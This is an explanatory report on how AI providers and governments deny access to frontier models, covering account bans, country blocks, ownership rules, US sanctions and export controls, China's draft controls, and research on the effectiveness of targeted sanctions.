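# Denying access to frontier AI models: named actors or whole countries

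## What does it mean to deny someone access to an AI model?

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day, such as the models behind Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. Most people who use one don't have a copy of it, but send requests over the internet to the computers that run it. The provider, the company that runs the model and sells access to it, can therefore refuse a customer or cut them off later, and a government can order it to do so.

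Refusals come in two broad kinds. An actor-level restriction targets a person, group, company or set of accounts that the provider has identified. A blanket restriction covers a whole class of people, such as everyone of a given nationality, regardless of what each person has done. A country block is a blanket restriction on all users located in a given country.

The idea that controlling access could improve safety predates ChatGPT. In *Structured access*, Shevlane (2022) wanted to shift the debate from whether researchers should publish their AI systems to how developers should structure other people's use of them. Shevlane favoured arm's-length use through the cloud, and discussed the objection that such control concentrates power in AI developers.

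### The routes to a model

Members of the public mostly use a model through a website or phone app, after opening an account with the provider. Software developers more often use an API (application programming interface), which lets their own programs send requests to the model. Many products depend on an API, so a provider that cuts off one company may also affect people who have never dealt with the provider. In June 2025 Anthropic withdrew most of the coding tool Windsurf's access to Claude, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*, and this affected programmers who had been using Claude through Windsurf.

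Businesses can also go through a cloud marketplace, where a cloud company rents out other firms' models on its own computers and the provider has less control. According to Anthropic's guide *Claude in Amazon Bedrock*, Amazon sets the criteria for access to each Claude model in its marketplace, Bedrock, and Anthropic's staff cannot get into the machines that answer the requests. To withdraw a model from Bedrock, Anthropic has to ask Amazon. In June 2026, it asked Amazon to revoke access to two models for "all users in all regions", LBC reported in *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*.

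The last route is to download the model itself. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that turn its input into output. Anyone with adequate hardware can then run this open-weight model. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) stress in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that releasing weights is irreversible. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can remove a copy, which hinders casual users, but determined users find another copy or already have one. A licence that forbids certain uses also does little to stop them. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites the alleged military use of Meta's open-weight models, which Meta's licence prohibited. To deny access effectively, a developer has to act before the download, for instance by releasing the weights only to credentialed researchers.

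On the other routes, a provider can refuse access at several points. OpenAI blocks customers who pay with methods from countries it does not serve, and account holders who travel to such a country may have trouble logging in (OpenAI, *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*). A provider can also refuse access, fully or partially, during use. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, noted that cloud access lets a provider track what users do and cap how fast they send requests. Google DeepMind's safety researchers suggest restricting users who often trigger its monitors, as one of several safeguards against misuse (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*).

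### From one account to everyone

Restrictions run from very narrow to total, and each step calls for different knowledge about the user.

| Who is refused | What the provider must establish | Who else may lose access |
|---|---|---|
| One account | That its user broke a rule | Anyone who shares the account |
| A cluster of accounts | That the same people run them | Strangers grouped in by mistake |
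| A named company | Which accounts its staff use | The company's own customers |
| Companies it owns | Who owns each business customer | Subsidiaries with harmless business |
| A country's residents | Where the user is | Every resident, and visitors |
| A nationality | The user's citizenship | Every citizen, wherever they live |
| Everyone | Nothing | All users |

Bans on single accounts are routine. Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* lists repeated breaches of the company's usage policy and creating an account from an unsupported location among the grounds for a ban. Banning a cluster of accounts takes more investigation, because the provider has to decide whether separate accounts belong together. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned a group of ChatGPT accounts, very likely run from Russia, that had been promoting a supposed think tank called the International Burke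 Institute (OpenAI, *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*, 2026).

The clearest example of denying access to a company involves two American rivals. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to the Claude API in August 2025 after finding that OpenAI engineers had used Anthropic's coding tool in testing GPT-5. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, but did not make clear whether OpenAI would qualify.

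A month later Anthropic adopted an ownership rule, which extends a restriction from one party to the companies it owns. Under *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), Anthropic refuses to serve a business, wherever it operates, if companies headquartered in an unsupported region, such as China, directly or indirectly own more than 50% of it. This rule does not fit neatly into either kind of restriction, because Anthropic examines each customer's owners but disqualifies them for where they are headquartered rather than for anything they have done.

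Country blocks and nationality bans affect different people. A country block on China stops a French citizen living in Shanghai but not a Chinese citizen living in Paris, while a ban on Chinese nationals would do the reverse. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Dean Ball, a former White House official quoted by LBC, concluded that users should expect to have to prove their citizenship. Anthropic had to comply at once, so it switched off both models for all customers, including US citizens.

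All of these rules admit anyone they do not exclude, including people the provider knows nothing about. A provider can also reverse the default and admit only users it has approved, which keeps those people out. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a study of how to give cyber defenders an advantage over attackers, sets out a scale on which developers would promote access to low-risk capabilities, manage access to riskier ones through identity checks and finer controls, and "deny by default" for the most dangerous, with access for a few vetted defenders. Amazon's marketplace already uses both defaults. Any Bedrock customer can use Claude Fable 5.1, but Claude Mythos 5.1 requires verification.

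A country can be denied access without being named. OpenAI publishes only a list of the countries where it supports its API, so any place missing from the list is excluded.

### Two ways to get it wrong

A rule for denying access can mistakenly let in a malicious user or shut out an innocent one. With a given amount of information about users, a provider can usually reduce one error only by accepting more of the other.

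Because malicious users are rare, even an accurate detector can ban more innocent users than malicious ones. Suppose a hypothetical country has 10 million users, of whom 1,000 are malicious, and the provider's detector catches 90% of the malicious users and wrongly flags one innocent user in a thousand. The provider would ban 900 malicious users and about 10,000 innocent ones, so roughly eleven in twelve bans would be mistakes. Blocking the whole country would shut out 9,999,000 innocent users along with all 1,000 malicious ones, provided none of the malicious users found a way around the block.

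Between January and June 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, according to its *System Trust and Reporting*. Users won about a tenth of the appeals, and fewer than four in every thousand bans were reversed. Neither number is the rate of wrongful bans, because some innocent people never appeal, some lose when they should have won, and an unknown share of the banned accounts may be throwaways whose owners opened another. Counts of bans also leave out the malicious users whom Anthropic failed to notice.

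Country blocks also produce both errors. The operators who promoted the Burke Institute got past OpenAI's block on Russia with VPNs, which make a user appear to be somewhere else. OpenAI also warns ordinary customers that after a trip to an unsupported country, they may still see an error message at home until they clear their browser's stored data.

### Four threats, with different needs

How much denying someone access to a model hinders them depends on what they wanted it for. The four most important threats here differ in how many requests they require, how long access must last and how capable the model must be. Much of the public evidence comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which can report only the misuse they caught and have an interest in looking vigilant.

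**State espionage and hacking.** Some of this work takes very few requests. OpenAI found a small set of accounts, probably Chinese in origin, whose users asked for information about Americans and the locations of federal buildings, and drafted emails inviting state officials and policy analysts to paid consultations (summarised in Insurance Journal's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers*, 2026). Writing a phishing email, which tricks its reader into giving up a password or opening a harmful file, also takes few requests. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a cluster of Chinese-language accounts that wanted help with phishing. Looking for unknown flaws in software is more demanding, so a hacker doing it wants the strongest model available and long stretches of work from it.

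**Covert influence operations** are deceptive attempts to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind them. They can require very little AI. The people behind the Burke Institute used ChatGPT for isolated promotional posts, replies and some logos. The institute's apparent scholarship relied on copying, and 34 of the 36 articles that OpenAI sampled from its website were copies of existing work. An operation like this needs only brief periods of access, and many models can write a passable social media post. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that such actors may use different models at different stages, so losing access to one may not end the campaign.

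**Ordinary crime**, especially fraud, depends more on uninterrupted access. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network that posed as a dating agency to trap young men in Indonesia, combining typed requests to ChatGPT with an automated chatbot. OpenAI thought the network was probably defrauding hundreds of victims a month. Conversations with victims go on for days or weeks, so an interruption costs the fraudsters money. But they have little need for a frontier model, and a cheaper one may work nearly as well.

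**Distillation**, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, is a different sort of threat because the user wants the model's abilities rather than any particular answer. Nathan Lambert's *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published in Interconnects, traces the original technical sense to a 2015 paper by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean. In that sense, the weaker "student" model learns to match the probabilities that the "teacher" assigns to each possible output. Someone distilling a model through an API usually gets only its finished text, so they write a large number of prompts, collect the teacher's answers, and train the student to predict those answers word by word. A developer can also have the teacher grade the student's attempts and use the grades to train the student.

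Distillation is not improper in itself. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, but they object when rivals do it without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The totals ranged from over 150,000 exchanges for DeepSeek to over 13 million for MiniMax. Anthropic competes with these companies and campaigns for tighter export controls, so it has reasons to present the threat as large. But US security agencies have since made a similar accusation against six companies, involving millions of requests to four American model families, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

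Anthropic's figures average fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy legitimate customer could easily reach, so a provider that looks at accounts one at a time may see nothing odd. How much the copying helps is less certain than its scale. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert considers some of the reported samples very small, perhaps enough for an experiment, and thinks distillation matters most when a model is learning from worked examples of reasoning. Still, distillation at scale requires a large volume of exchanges, which the other three threats often do not. If the provider bans an account late, the copier also keeps every answer already collected.

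### What a restriction is for

People who impose a restriction may want to stop someone from using a model, to slow them down or raise their costs, or to signal disapproval. Critics and defenders of the same measure often fail to address each other's arguments because they have different aims in mind.

The US order of June 2026 was meant "to keep the technology out of the hands of all foreign nationals", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). That is hard to do for long. *Asymmetry by Design* points out that a determined adversary can turn to open models just behind the frontier, steal an advanced model or build its own. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones. Someone refused a closed model may therefore be able to download a comparable one within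 months.

Delaying access can still be useful. A few months may be enough for defenders to repair the flaws that a new model can find, and a company that must keep replacing its accounts spends money and staff time doing so. Anthropic likewise describes its defences against distillation as making attacks "harder to execute and easier to identify". Such measures should be judged by how much they delay the target or raise its costs, so a few evasions do not show that they failed.

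Signals are harder to judge. When Anthropic announced its ownership rule, it gave practical reasons, including that Chinese law can compel companies to share data, but it also appealed to "democratic values" and urged other AI companies to take decisive action. Such a declaration can influence allies, competitors and legislators even if the companies it names keep using Claude through intermediaries, but innocent customers still lose access.

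## Who can refuse access, and on what authority?

A provider can turn away almost any customer because its contract allows it to. A government needs legal authority to make a provider refuse someone. Legislators designed the main US powers for bank accounts, trade and shipments of goods, before chatbots existed. These powers apply fully to some customers but hardly at all to others.

### Refusal by contract

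A business that uses Claude through the API agrees to Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which make Anthropic's policy on supported countries part of the contract. The policy also binds the customer's users, so a Canadian company with an app built on Claude would break the contract by offering it in a country that Anthropic doesn't serve. The customer must also answer reasonable requests to verify its identity and its use of the service. The customer may not resell access or use Claude to train a competing model unless Anthropic approves.

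These terms give Anthropic wide discretion. It can suspend a customer if it reasonably believes the customer or one of its users has broken the rules, and it accepts no liability for the resulting losses. It can also end the contract "for convenience" with 30 days' notice, or immediately if it believes the law prohibits the service. Most disputes go to private arbitration.

Under its contract with users, Anthropic can act on a suspicion that would not satisfy a court. But a contract is a weak deterrent. Anthropic can close an account and make a legal claim against its owner, but it can't fine or imprison anyone, and a person who reaches Claude through an intermediary may never have agreed to the terms.

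### Which countries the providers leave out

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all limit their services to certain countries. In June 2026, the lists of supported countries for OpenAI's API and Google's Gemini API both omitted mainland China, Hong Kong, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Syria. Anthropic says it does not permit its products in China, and attributes its regional limits to "legal, regulatory, and security risks".

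OpenAI served Afghanistan and Myanmar, which Google left out, while Google served Venezuela, which OpenAI left out. If both companies were only doing what US law requires, their country lists should be nearly identical, so at least one of them is making its own judgements about risk or business.

China is the most important example. The United States has a general ban on doing business with North Korea but not with China, so American providers exclude China largely by choice. The Chinese government doesn't want American chatbots either. In February 2023, regulators told companies including Tencent and Ant Group not to offer ChatGPT to the public, according to a Nikkei Asia report cited in Lu's *OpenAI Pulls the Plug on China*.

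A list can also split a country. OpenAI supports Ukraine "with certain exceptions", probably because US sanctions cover regions under Russian occupation.

A company's list of countries where it offers a model may apply to only one way of accessing that model. Google advises people outside its listed countries to try the Gemini API through Vertex AI, its cloud platform for businesses. They may not be able to use Vertex AI either, but a country's absence from the list doesn't prove that Google refuses to sell Gemini there.

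### OpenAI's block of July 2024

For more than a year, OpenAI only partly enforced its exclusion of China. It blocked the ChatGPT website there from the beginning, but developers told Lu that they could send requests to the API from a Chinese internet address without a VPN. The requests sometimes failed, which suggested to Lu that OpenAI may have known where they came from.

In June 2024 OpenAI warned developers by email that on 9 July it would start blocking API traffic from all unsupported countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to Caixin Global's *OpenAI Enforces Harsher API Restrictions on Unsupported Countries* (2024).

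OpenAI didn't explain the timing. Lu suggested several possible motives, including anger at Chinese hackers, worry that Chinese developers were distilling OpenAI's models, and an expectation that Washington would soon regulate access through the cloud.

The developers Lu interviewed were not very surprised, and many already sent their requests through intermediaries. Chinese AI companies nevertheless saw a chance to win customers. Zhipu AI offered new users 150 million free tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and Baidu made its flagship model free for the first time.

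### The same models through a cloud company

OpenAI's models remained available in China through Azure, the cloud platform of Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer. On 25 June 2024, the day many Chinese developers learned of the coming block, Microsoft used its official account on the messaging app WeChat to publish a step-by-step guide to moving from OpenAI to Azure.

Business customers in China had to apply with their company's details or a work email address, and Lu found that the process was fairly easy. Some customers reported using the models to train their own, which Microsoft said broke its terms of service.

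OpenAI was a startup with no sales quota to meet in China, so it was free to leave for reasons other than revenue. Microsoft had five Azure regions there and ambitious sales targets for each part of the world, so OpenAI's departure looked like an opportunity.

Anthropic's March 2024 terms for businesses buying Claude through Google's cloud allowed use only in countries that Anthropic itself supported (Anthropic, 2024). For a country block to work, a provider needs a clause like this with every company that resells its models, and needs those companies to enforce it.

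### What the US government can forbid

Four American powers matter most for AI access. Two belong to the Treasury and two to the Commerce Department.

**Treasury sanctions on named persons.** The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control keeps lists of sanctioned people and organisations, the best known of which is the Specially Designated Nationals list. US companies generally may not deal with anyone on that list without the Treasury's permission. The ban covers services as well as goods, so an American provider has to refuse to let a sanctioned hacker download a program or use a chatbot.

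**Comprehensive sanctions** extend a similar prohibition to almost everyone in a country, though the Treasury grants some exceptions. Learn Export Compliance's *Navigating the Export Implications of Cloud Computing* cites Iran and North Korea as examples, and stresses that cloud companies must obey sanctions like any other American business. Providers pass this duty on to their customers, as in Anthropic's commercial terms, which forbid customers to give access to people, organisations or countries under US sanctions.

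The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, maintains the **Entity List**. A company needs a licence to send controlled goods, software or technology to a foreign party on the list. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises the government to list foreign persons it considers a threat to national security or foreign policy. The bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) summarises the law and delays until 10 January 2027 a separate rule that would extend such restrictions to listed companies' affiliates.

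The Entity List is narrower than Treasury sanctions because it restricts what someone can receive rather than all business with them. If a Chinese AI laboratory were on the Entity List but not under Treasury sanctions, an American company would need a licence to ship it a controlled chip but might not need one to sell it a chatbot subscription.

**"Is-informed" letters** tell one company that a particular activity now requires a licence from Commerce. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the 2018 act permits this where Commerce sees a possible link to weapons of mass destruction. Commerce has often used these letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. The government doesn't publish them, but a public restriction often follows.

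A letter from Commerce is fast and doesn't warn the target in advance. But it doesn't show other companies what the government considers dangerous, and outsiders can't easily check whether Commerce treats competitors equally. Just Security raised both concerns about the June 2026 order to Anthropic, which it thought most likely rested on the 2018 act. The government hadn't published the order or its legal basis.

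| Power | Whom it covers | What needs permission | Does it reach use of a hosted model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury sanctions on named persons | Listed people and organisations | Nearly all dealings, including services | Yes |
| Comprehensive sanctions | Almost everyone in a country | Nearly all trade, including services | Yes, with exceptions |
| Entity List | Listed foreign parties | Receiving controlled goods, software or technology | Probably not |
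| "Is-informed" letter | Whomever the letter describes | Whatever the letter describes | Possibly |

### Is using a model over the internet an export?

The answers in the last column are uncertain because of how export law defines an export. Under Commerce's Export Administration Regulations, an export generally requires something to move across a border, or someone to disclose technology or source code to a foreigner. Running a calculation for a customer involves neither, as Timewell, a Japanese company, points out.

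Commerce reached the same conclusion in January 2009. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) answered an October 2008 question about how the regulations applied to cloud computing, in which customers store data or run programs on another company's machines. The answer was an advisory opinion, a written interpretation of the bureau's own rules. The software industry group BSA (2023) quotes the opinion's central reasoning, that the cloud company is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

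That opinion dealt with computing power. A later enquirer asked about finished software, describing an online shop whose customers could use every feature of a program in the cloud without downloading it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2014) took the same view. The lawyer DeButts (2014) thought this completed the explanation of how companies could lawfully offer cloud software to people abroad without export authorisation.

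According to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), Commerce's exemption applied only if foreign users could not download the software and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

This reasoning mostly favours the provider of a frontier model. When someone in Shanghai sends Claude a question, the weights and the code that runs them stay on the provider's computers, and only text comes back. Under the Commerce Department's interpretation, the provider has not exported the model.

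However, if a model's text explained how to make a controlled item, using technical knowledge that wasn't public, the user would arguably have received controlled technology. The 2009 and 2014 opinions didn't need to address this because they concerned storage, calculation and ordinary programs. Learn Export Compliance compares a cloud company under the 2009 opinion to a telephone carrier, which isn't responsible for what its customers say. The comparison fits a rented server better than a chatbot, because the chatbot provider's own model produces half of the conversation.

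Commerce's traditional view also makes the June 2026 order harder to explain. If a foreigner's use of Claude is not an export, an ordinary export licence requirement should not apply to it. One possible legal basis is the power behind "is-informed" letters, which Just Security describes as covering "any activity" with a possible link to weapons of mass destruction. That could include providing a service, but it is much less clear whether the power extends to every foreign user of a general-purpose model. Just Security called the order's breadth unprecedented.

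Congress could settle the matter by passing a law. The Remote Access Security Act would create a parallel legal category for remote access, which Commerce could then control, without changing the definition of an export. The House has passed it twice, but according to Timewell, it stalled in the Senate both times and was not law as of August 2026.

A second, more modest bill, the Cloud Security Act, would allow cloud companies to voluntarily report suspected misuse to Commerce. Congressmen Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced it in June 2026. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) quotes Gottheimer's complaint that adversaries were "simply renting what they can't buy".

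Japan's export law is similar to American law in this respect. It defines goods as movable property, and a server that a foreign customer uses remotely doesn't move. Timewell warns that Japanese controls can still cover software running on the server, because the official guidance treats online software differently from storage.

### The rule on model weights that never took effect

Export law fits model weights better than API access, because a company that sends weights abroad actually transfers something. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security tried to control weights through its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule created a new control on the weights of certain advanced models if the developers had not released them publicly. It also set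 up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, which sorted countries into tiers.

This was an unusually large blanket restriction. It would not have affected most users of American chatbots, because they never receive the weights.

According to a notice from the Bureau of Industry and Security, companies had 120 days to comply with most of the rule, until mid-May 2025. American industry and allied governments objected. That May, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, arguing that the rule "would have stifled American innovation".

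But the text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, and companies were unsure which parts still applied. Commerce rescinded it in November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the rescission also removed the special export classification for model weights. That was the government's only export category written specifically for frontier models, and the government removed it five months after ordering Anthropic to keep two such models from all foreigners.

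### The November 2026 rule on remote use of chips

Chinese companies that could not buy the most advanced American chips had been able to rent time on them in other countries, and the 2009 opinion meant that this usually required no licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which also ended the Diffusion Rule, introduced a control to stop these rentals. It took effect on 19 November 2026.

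Commerce did not declare that renting a chip is an export. Instead, it attached a condition to the physical chip, which does cross borders. The control works as follows:

1. A company wants to export advanced chips, or to pass them on to someone else abroad.
2. It has to find out whether they are going to a data centre that will provide a large amount of computing power to restricted customers.
3. A customer is restricted if it, or its ultimate parent company, has its headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, a group that includes China.
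4. If the exporter knows that such customers will get more than the permitted amount, it needs a licence, and Commerce decides each application case by case.

The permitted amount is 12 million units of "total processing performance", Commerce's measure of how fast chips can calculate. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, scores roughly 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. A Chinese startup could still rent enough chips for a modest project, but developers train frontier models on many thousands.

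The limit applies to networked data centres together if they share resources as a unified whole, so splitting the work between buildings doesn't avoid it. A data centre that buys chips for permitted customers needs a licence to switch to restricted customers later. Data centres already serving restricted customers above the limit have 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, or they "face future export restrictions". Commerce made an exception for the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use, because it didn't consider them an equal threat.

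The headquarters test, like Anthropic's ownership rule, depends on who controls a company rather than on a user's location or passport. It restricts a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore even if all its staff are Singaporean, but it should not restrict a French bank's branch in Shanghai. To apply the test, data centres and chip exporters have to investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners, which is much harder than checking an internet address.

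The government used an ordinary country-based restriction alongside this test. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where Commerce sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with an American parent are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. Commerce threatened further measures, including import restrictions, against countries that tolerate evasion.

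Wiley Rein concludes that the rule "materially narrows" Commerce's old exemption without entirely overturning it. The new control targets rented computing power, which a customer can use to train or run its own model. But a Chinese company that buys answers from an American provider's finished model is restricted mainly by the provider's terms.

There may also be disputes about whether earlier rental arrangements were legal. Morrison Foerster calls some of Commerce's statements on this "significant but contestable". Because this is an interim final rule, it applies while Commerce collects public comments, which it will do until 19 January 2027.

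### China's draft controls

China has started to restrict exports of its own AI, and it makes a similar distinction between handing over technology and providing a service. On 16 October 2026, two ministries published a draft revision of the catalogue of technologies that Chinese companies may not export freely. It covers 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI.

The draft bans outright the export of core technology from large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents designed for settings such as national defence (Chan, 2026, *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*). Other models could face restrictions if they have at least 2 trillion parameters or certain world-leading abilities. Two Chinese models, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max, already exceed that size.

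But the controls would not apply to foreigners who use a Chinese model through an API, website, app or online software service, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). They would apply when a company deploys overseas a model that contains restricted technology. So DeepSeek could keep selling access to customers in Brazil from computers in China, but might need permission to install the same model in a Brazilian data centre.

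China's draft excludes technology already made public through open-source releases or academic papers, so it doesn't cover open-weight models that anyone can download. For open-source exports that do need a licence, the commerce ministry promises a simpler procedure.

Leaving API access out of the draft suits China commercially, since its AI companies are winning foreign customers with low prices. The government also gives up little control, because a Chinese provider can still cut those customers off later. The authorities may want that option, as Reuters reported in July 2026 that they had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about limiting overseas access to the most advanced Chinese models. Public consultation on the draft closed on 15 November.

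## How well do targeted sanctions work?

Restrictions on access to AI models are too new for anyone to have counted how often they succeed. Governments have long imposed economic sanctions on whole countries and on named people and companies, and political scientists have built databases of the results. Some of the findings apply to AI, but others depend on features of trade and banking that AI access lacks.

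### Iraq and the turn to named targets

After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the UN banned nearly all trade with it. Drezner (2011), in *Sanctions Sometimes Smart*, collected estimates of the damage. Iraq's GDP fell by about half, and the price of a family's monthly food rose 250-fold in five years. One researcher estimated that the sanctions caused between 100,000 and 227,000 additional deaths among young children from August 1991 to March 1998, though the number remains disputed.

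Saddam Hussein stayed in power under sanctions and could largely choose who suffered from them. *Understanding Effectiveness of International Sanctions* (Biersteker, 2019) explains that he rewarded loyal supporters in Sunni areas and made the Shia population of the south-east bear most of the hardship.

Scholars argued that an authoritarian ruler depends more on a small group of supporters than on the public, and that when goods are scarce, the ruler can hand out access to them as a favour. Freezing the supporters' bank accounts and banning them from travel should therefore put more pressure on the ruler and spare everyone else. Between 1998 and 2003, the Swiss, German and Swedish governments brought officials and academics together to work out the practical details of such sanctions.

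Targeted sanctions, which diplomats also called "smart" sanctions, include asset freezes, travel bans, arms embargoes and bans on particular goods, such as diamonds. The Targeted Sanctions Consortium's *Designing United Nations Targeted Sanctions* (2012), the work of more than 40 scholars and officials, notes that all UN sanctions since 1994 had been targeted.

Drezner thinks smart sanctions spread partly because they suited everyone involved. Russia, China and France could keep trading with the target country, the United States and Britain kept sanctions as a tool, and humanitarian groups expected fewer victims. Their popularity is therefore weak evidence that they work.

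Some sanctions are also more targeted than others. The Consortium ranks them by how narrowly they are targeted, from measures against individuals, through arms embargoes and bans on single commodities, to restrictions on oil or finance that affect nearly everyone. In 2019 some UN sanctions lists contained only three to six people. UN sanctions on North Korea were technically targeted, but they covered so many sectors that Biersteker considered them very close to comprehensive.

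### How often do sanctions work at all?

Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott built the first large database of sanctions. In the 1990 edition they examined 115 cases since 1914 and counted 40 successes, or about 34%. Politicians and scholars widely cited the figure, including in the debate over whether to use sanctions or force against Iraq.

Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, went back through the 40 successes and accepted only five, which would make the success rate about 4%. He rejected the other 35 for these reasons:

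| Pape's objection | Cases |
|---|---|
| Direct or indirect use of force settled the dispute | 18 |
| No evidence that the target made the demanded concessions | 8 |
| The case was not an instance of economic sanctions | 6 |
| The outcome was unclear | 3 |

Half of the disagreement is about how to count cases in which a government uses sanctions and force together and the target gives in. Pape attributes these results to force because he wants to know what sanctions can do alone. His 4% figure is therefore too pessimistic for someone deciding whether to add sanctions to other measures.

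Pape also defines economic sanctions narrowly, as reductions in trade meant to make a government change its political behaviour. This excludes trade disputes and attempts to weaken an enemy's armed forces. The political scientist David Baldwin proposed a looser standard, under which sanctions partly succeed if they do any harm to a target that defies them. Pape objects that sanctions could never fail by that standard.

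Elliott defended the database in 1998, and the journal *International Security* published the exchange alongside *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*. Drezner thought the debate produced "far more heat than light". The third edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (2007), by Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, extended the analysis to 174 case studies, and scholars still commonly cite a success rate of about one in three. Another database, which Drezner cites, records at least partial concessions in 30% of cases and negotiated settlements in a further 25%. The share of sanctions that "work" ranges from under 5% to more than half, depending on the cases and the definition.

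### Separate success rates for separate aims

The Targeted Sanctions Consortium tried to reduce this confusion by scoring sanctions separately on each of three aims: to *coerce* a target into changing its behaviour, to *constrain* it by making a forbidden activity harder, or to *signal* that it has broken an international norm. Sanctions on al-Qaeda, for example, were meant to constrain, since nobody expected the group to negotiate.

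The Targeted Sanctions Consortium's final database covers 23 UN sanctions regimes from 1991 to 2014, according to the Graduate Institute, Geneva's *Targeted Sanctions*. Researchers divided them into 63 episodes, starting a new one whenever the UN significantly changed the type of sanction, its target, its purpose or its enforcement. The Consortium's scoring guide (Targeted Sanctions Consortium, 2019) uses one scale, from 1 to 5, for how fully the UN achieved each aim and another, from 0 to 5, for how much UN sanctions contributed. Sanctions count as effective if they score at least 4 on the first scale and at least 3 on the second, where a 3 means that they reinforced other measures.

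| Aim | Preliminary report, 2012 | Book, 2016 | Update, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coerce | 13% | 10% | 10% |
| Constrain | 42% | 27% | 23% |
| Signal | 43% | 27% | 29% |

The 2012 figures are less reliable than the later ones because the Consortium had only begun to analyse the 56 episodes they came from. *The effectiveness of United Nations targeted sanctions* (Biersteker, Tourinho and Eckert, 2016) compared the completed scores with every other variable in the database, and Biersteker gave the 2018 update in his interview. In all three versions, targeted sanctions were at least twice as likely to constrain as to coerce. The exact percentages are less certain, because with about 60 episodes, the fall from 27% to 23% amounts to two or three cases.

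The contribution score is the weakest part of the method. In the 56 episodes of the preliminary study, the UN always combined sanctions with other measures, including negotiations more than 90% of the time and some military force 55% of the time, so researchers had to judge how much of each result to credit to sanctions. Pape and Hufbauer disagreed over this problem, but a published scoring guide at least lets other scholars check the judgements.

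Biersteker defends an average success rate of about 20% by arguing that the Security Council deals with the world's most intractable conflicts. This is plausible but hard to test, because a database of UN sanctions contains few easy cases for comparison.

A provider that bans a hacker or a distiller mostly wants to constrain them, so the 23–27% range is the most relevant result here. The Consortium's definition of constraint is perhaps more useful to providers than the percentage. It doesn't require sanctions to stop the target completely. The table below paraphrases the five scores and adds an invented AI example for each.

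| Score | What happens to the target | A comparable result for someone denied a model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It experiences no noticeable limit | They carry on through another account they already had |
| 2 | It can manage the extra cost, and sanctions are mostly a nuisance | They open a new account the same day |
| 3 | It pays slightly more, or acts later or less often | They pay an intermediary and send fewer requests |
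| 4 | It pays more and makes minor changes of strategy | They move some of the work to a weaker model |
| 5 | It pays much more, changes strategy or struggles to continue | They abandon the most demanding part of the work |

Only the last two scores count as effective, so a ban doesn't count if it only makes the user spend an hour setting up a new account.

### Are targeted sanctions better than embargoes?

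Drezner writes that targeted sanctions appear "more humane but less effective" than comprehensive ones. To support the claim that they are more humane, he cites a study in which people's physical safety from their own government declined more under comprehensive sanctions than under targeted ones. *Targeted Versus Conventional Economic Sanctions*, which covers African countries from 1992 to 2008, found no statistically clear difference between the two types, so targeted sanctions may be less humane than their supporters hoped.

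David Cortright and George Lopez reviewed the UN sanctions of the 1990s and concluded that comprehensive sanctions had worked better than targeted ones. Elliott called the results of targeted sanctions disappointing in every case except Libya, which eventually renounced terrorism and its programmes to build weapons of mass destruction. Even there, secret negotiations and the unspoken threat of an invasion played a part. A former Iranian official estimated that financial sanctions on Iran had raised import prices by 10% to 30%, but the sanctions had not produced concessions by the time Drezner was writing.

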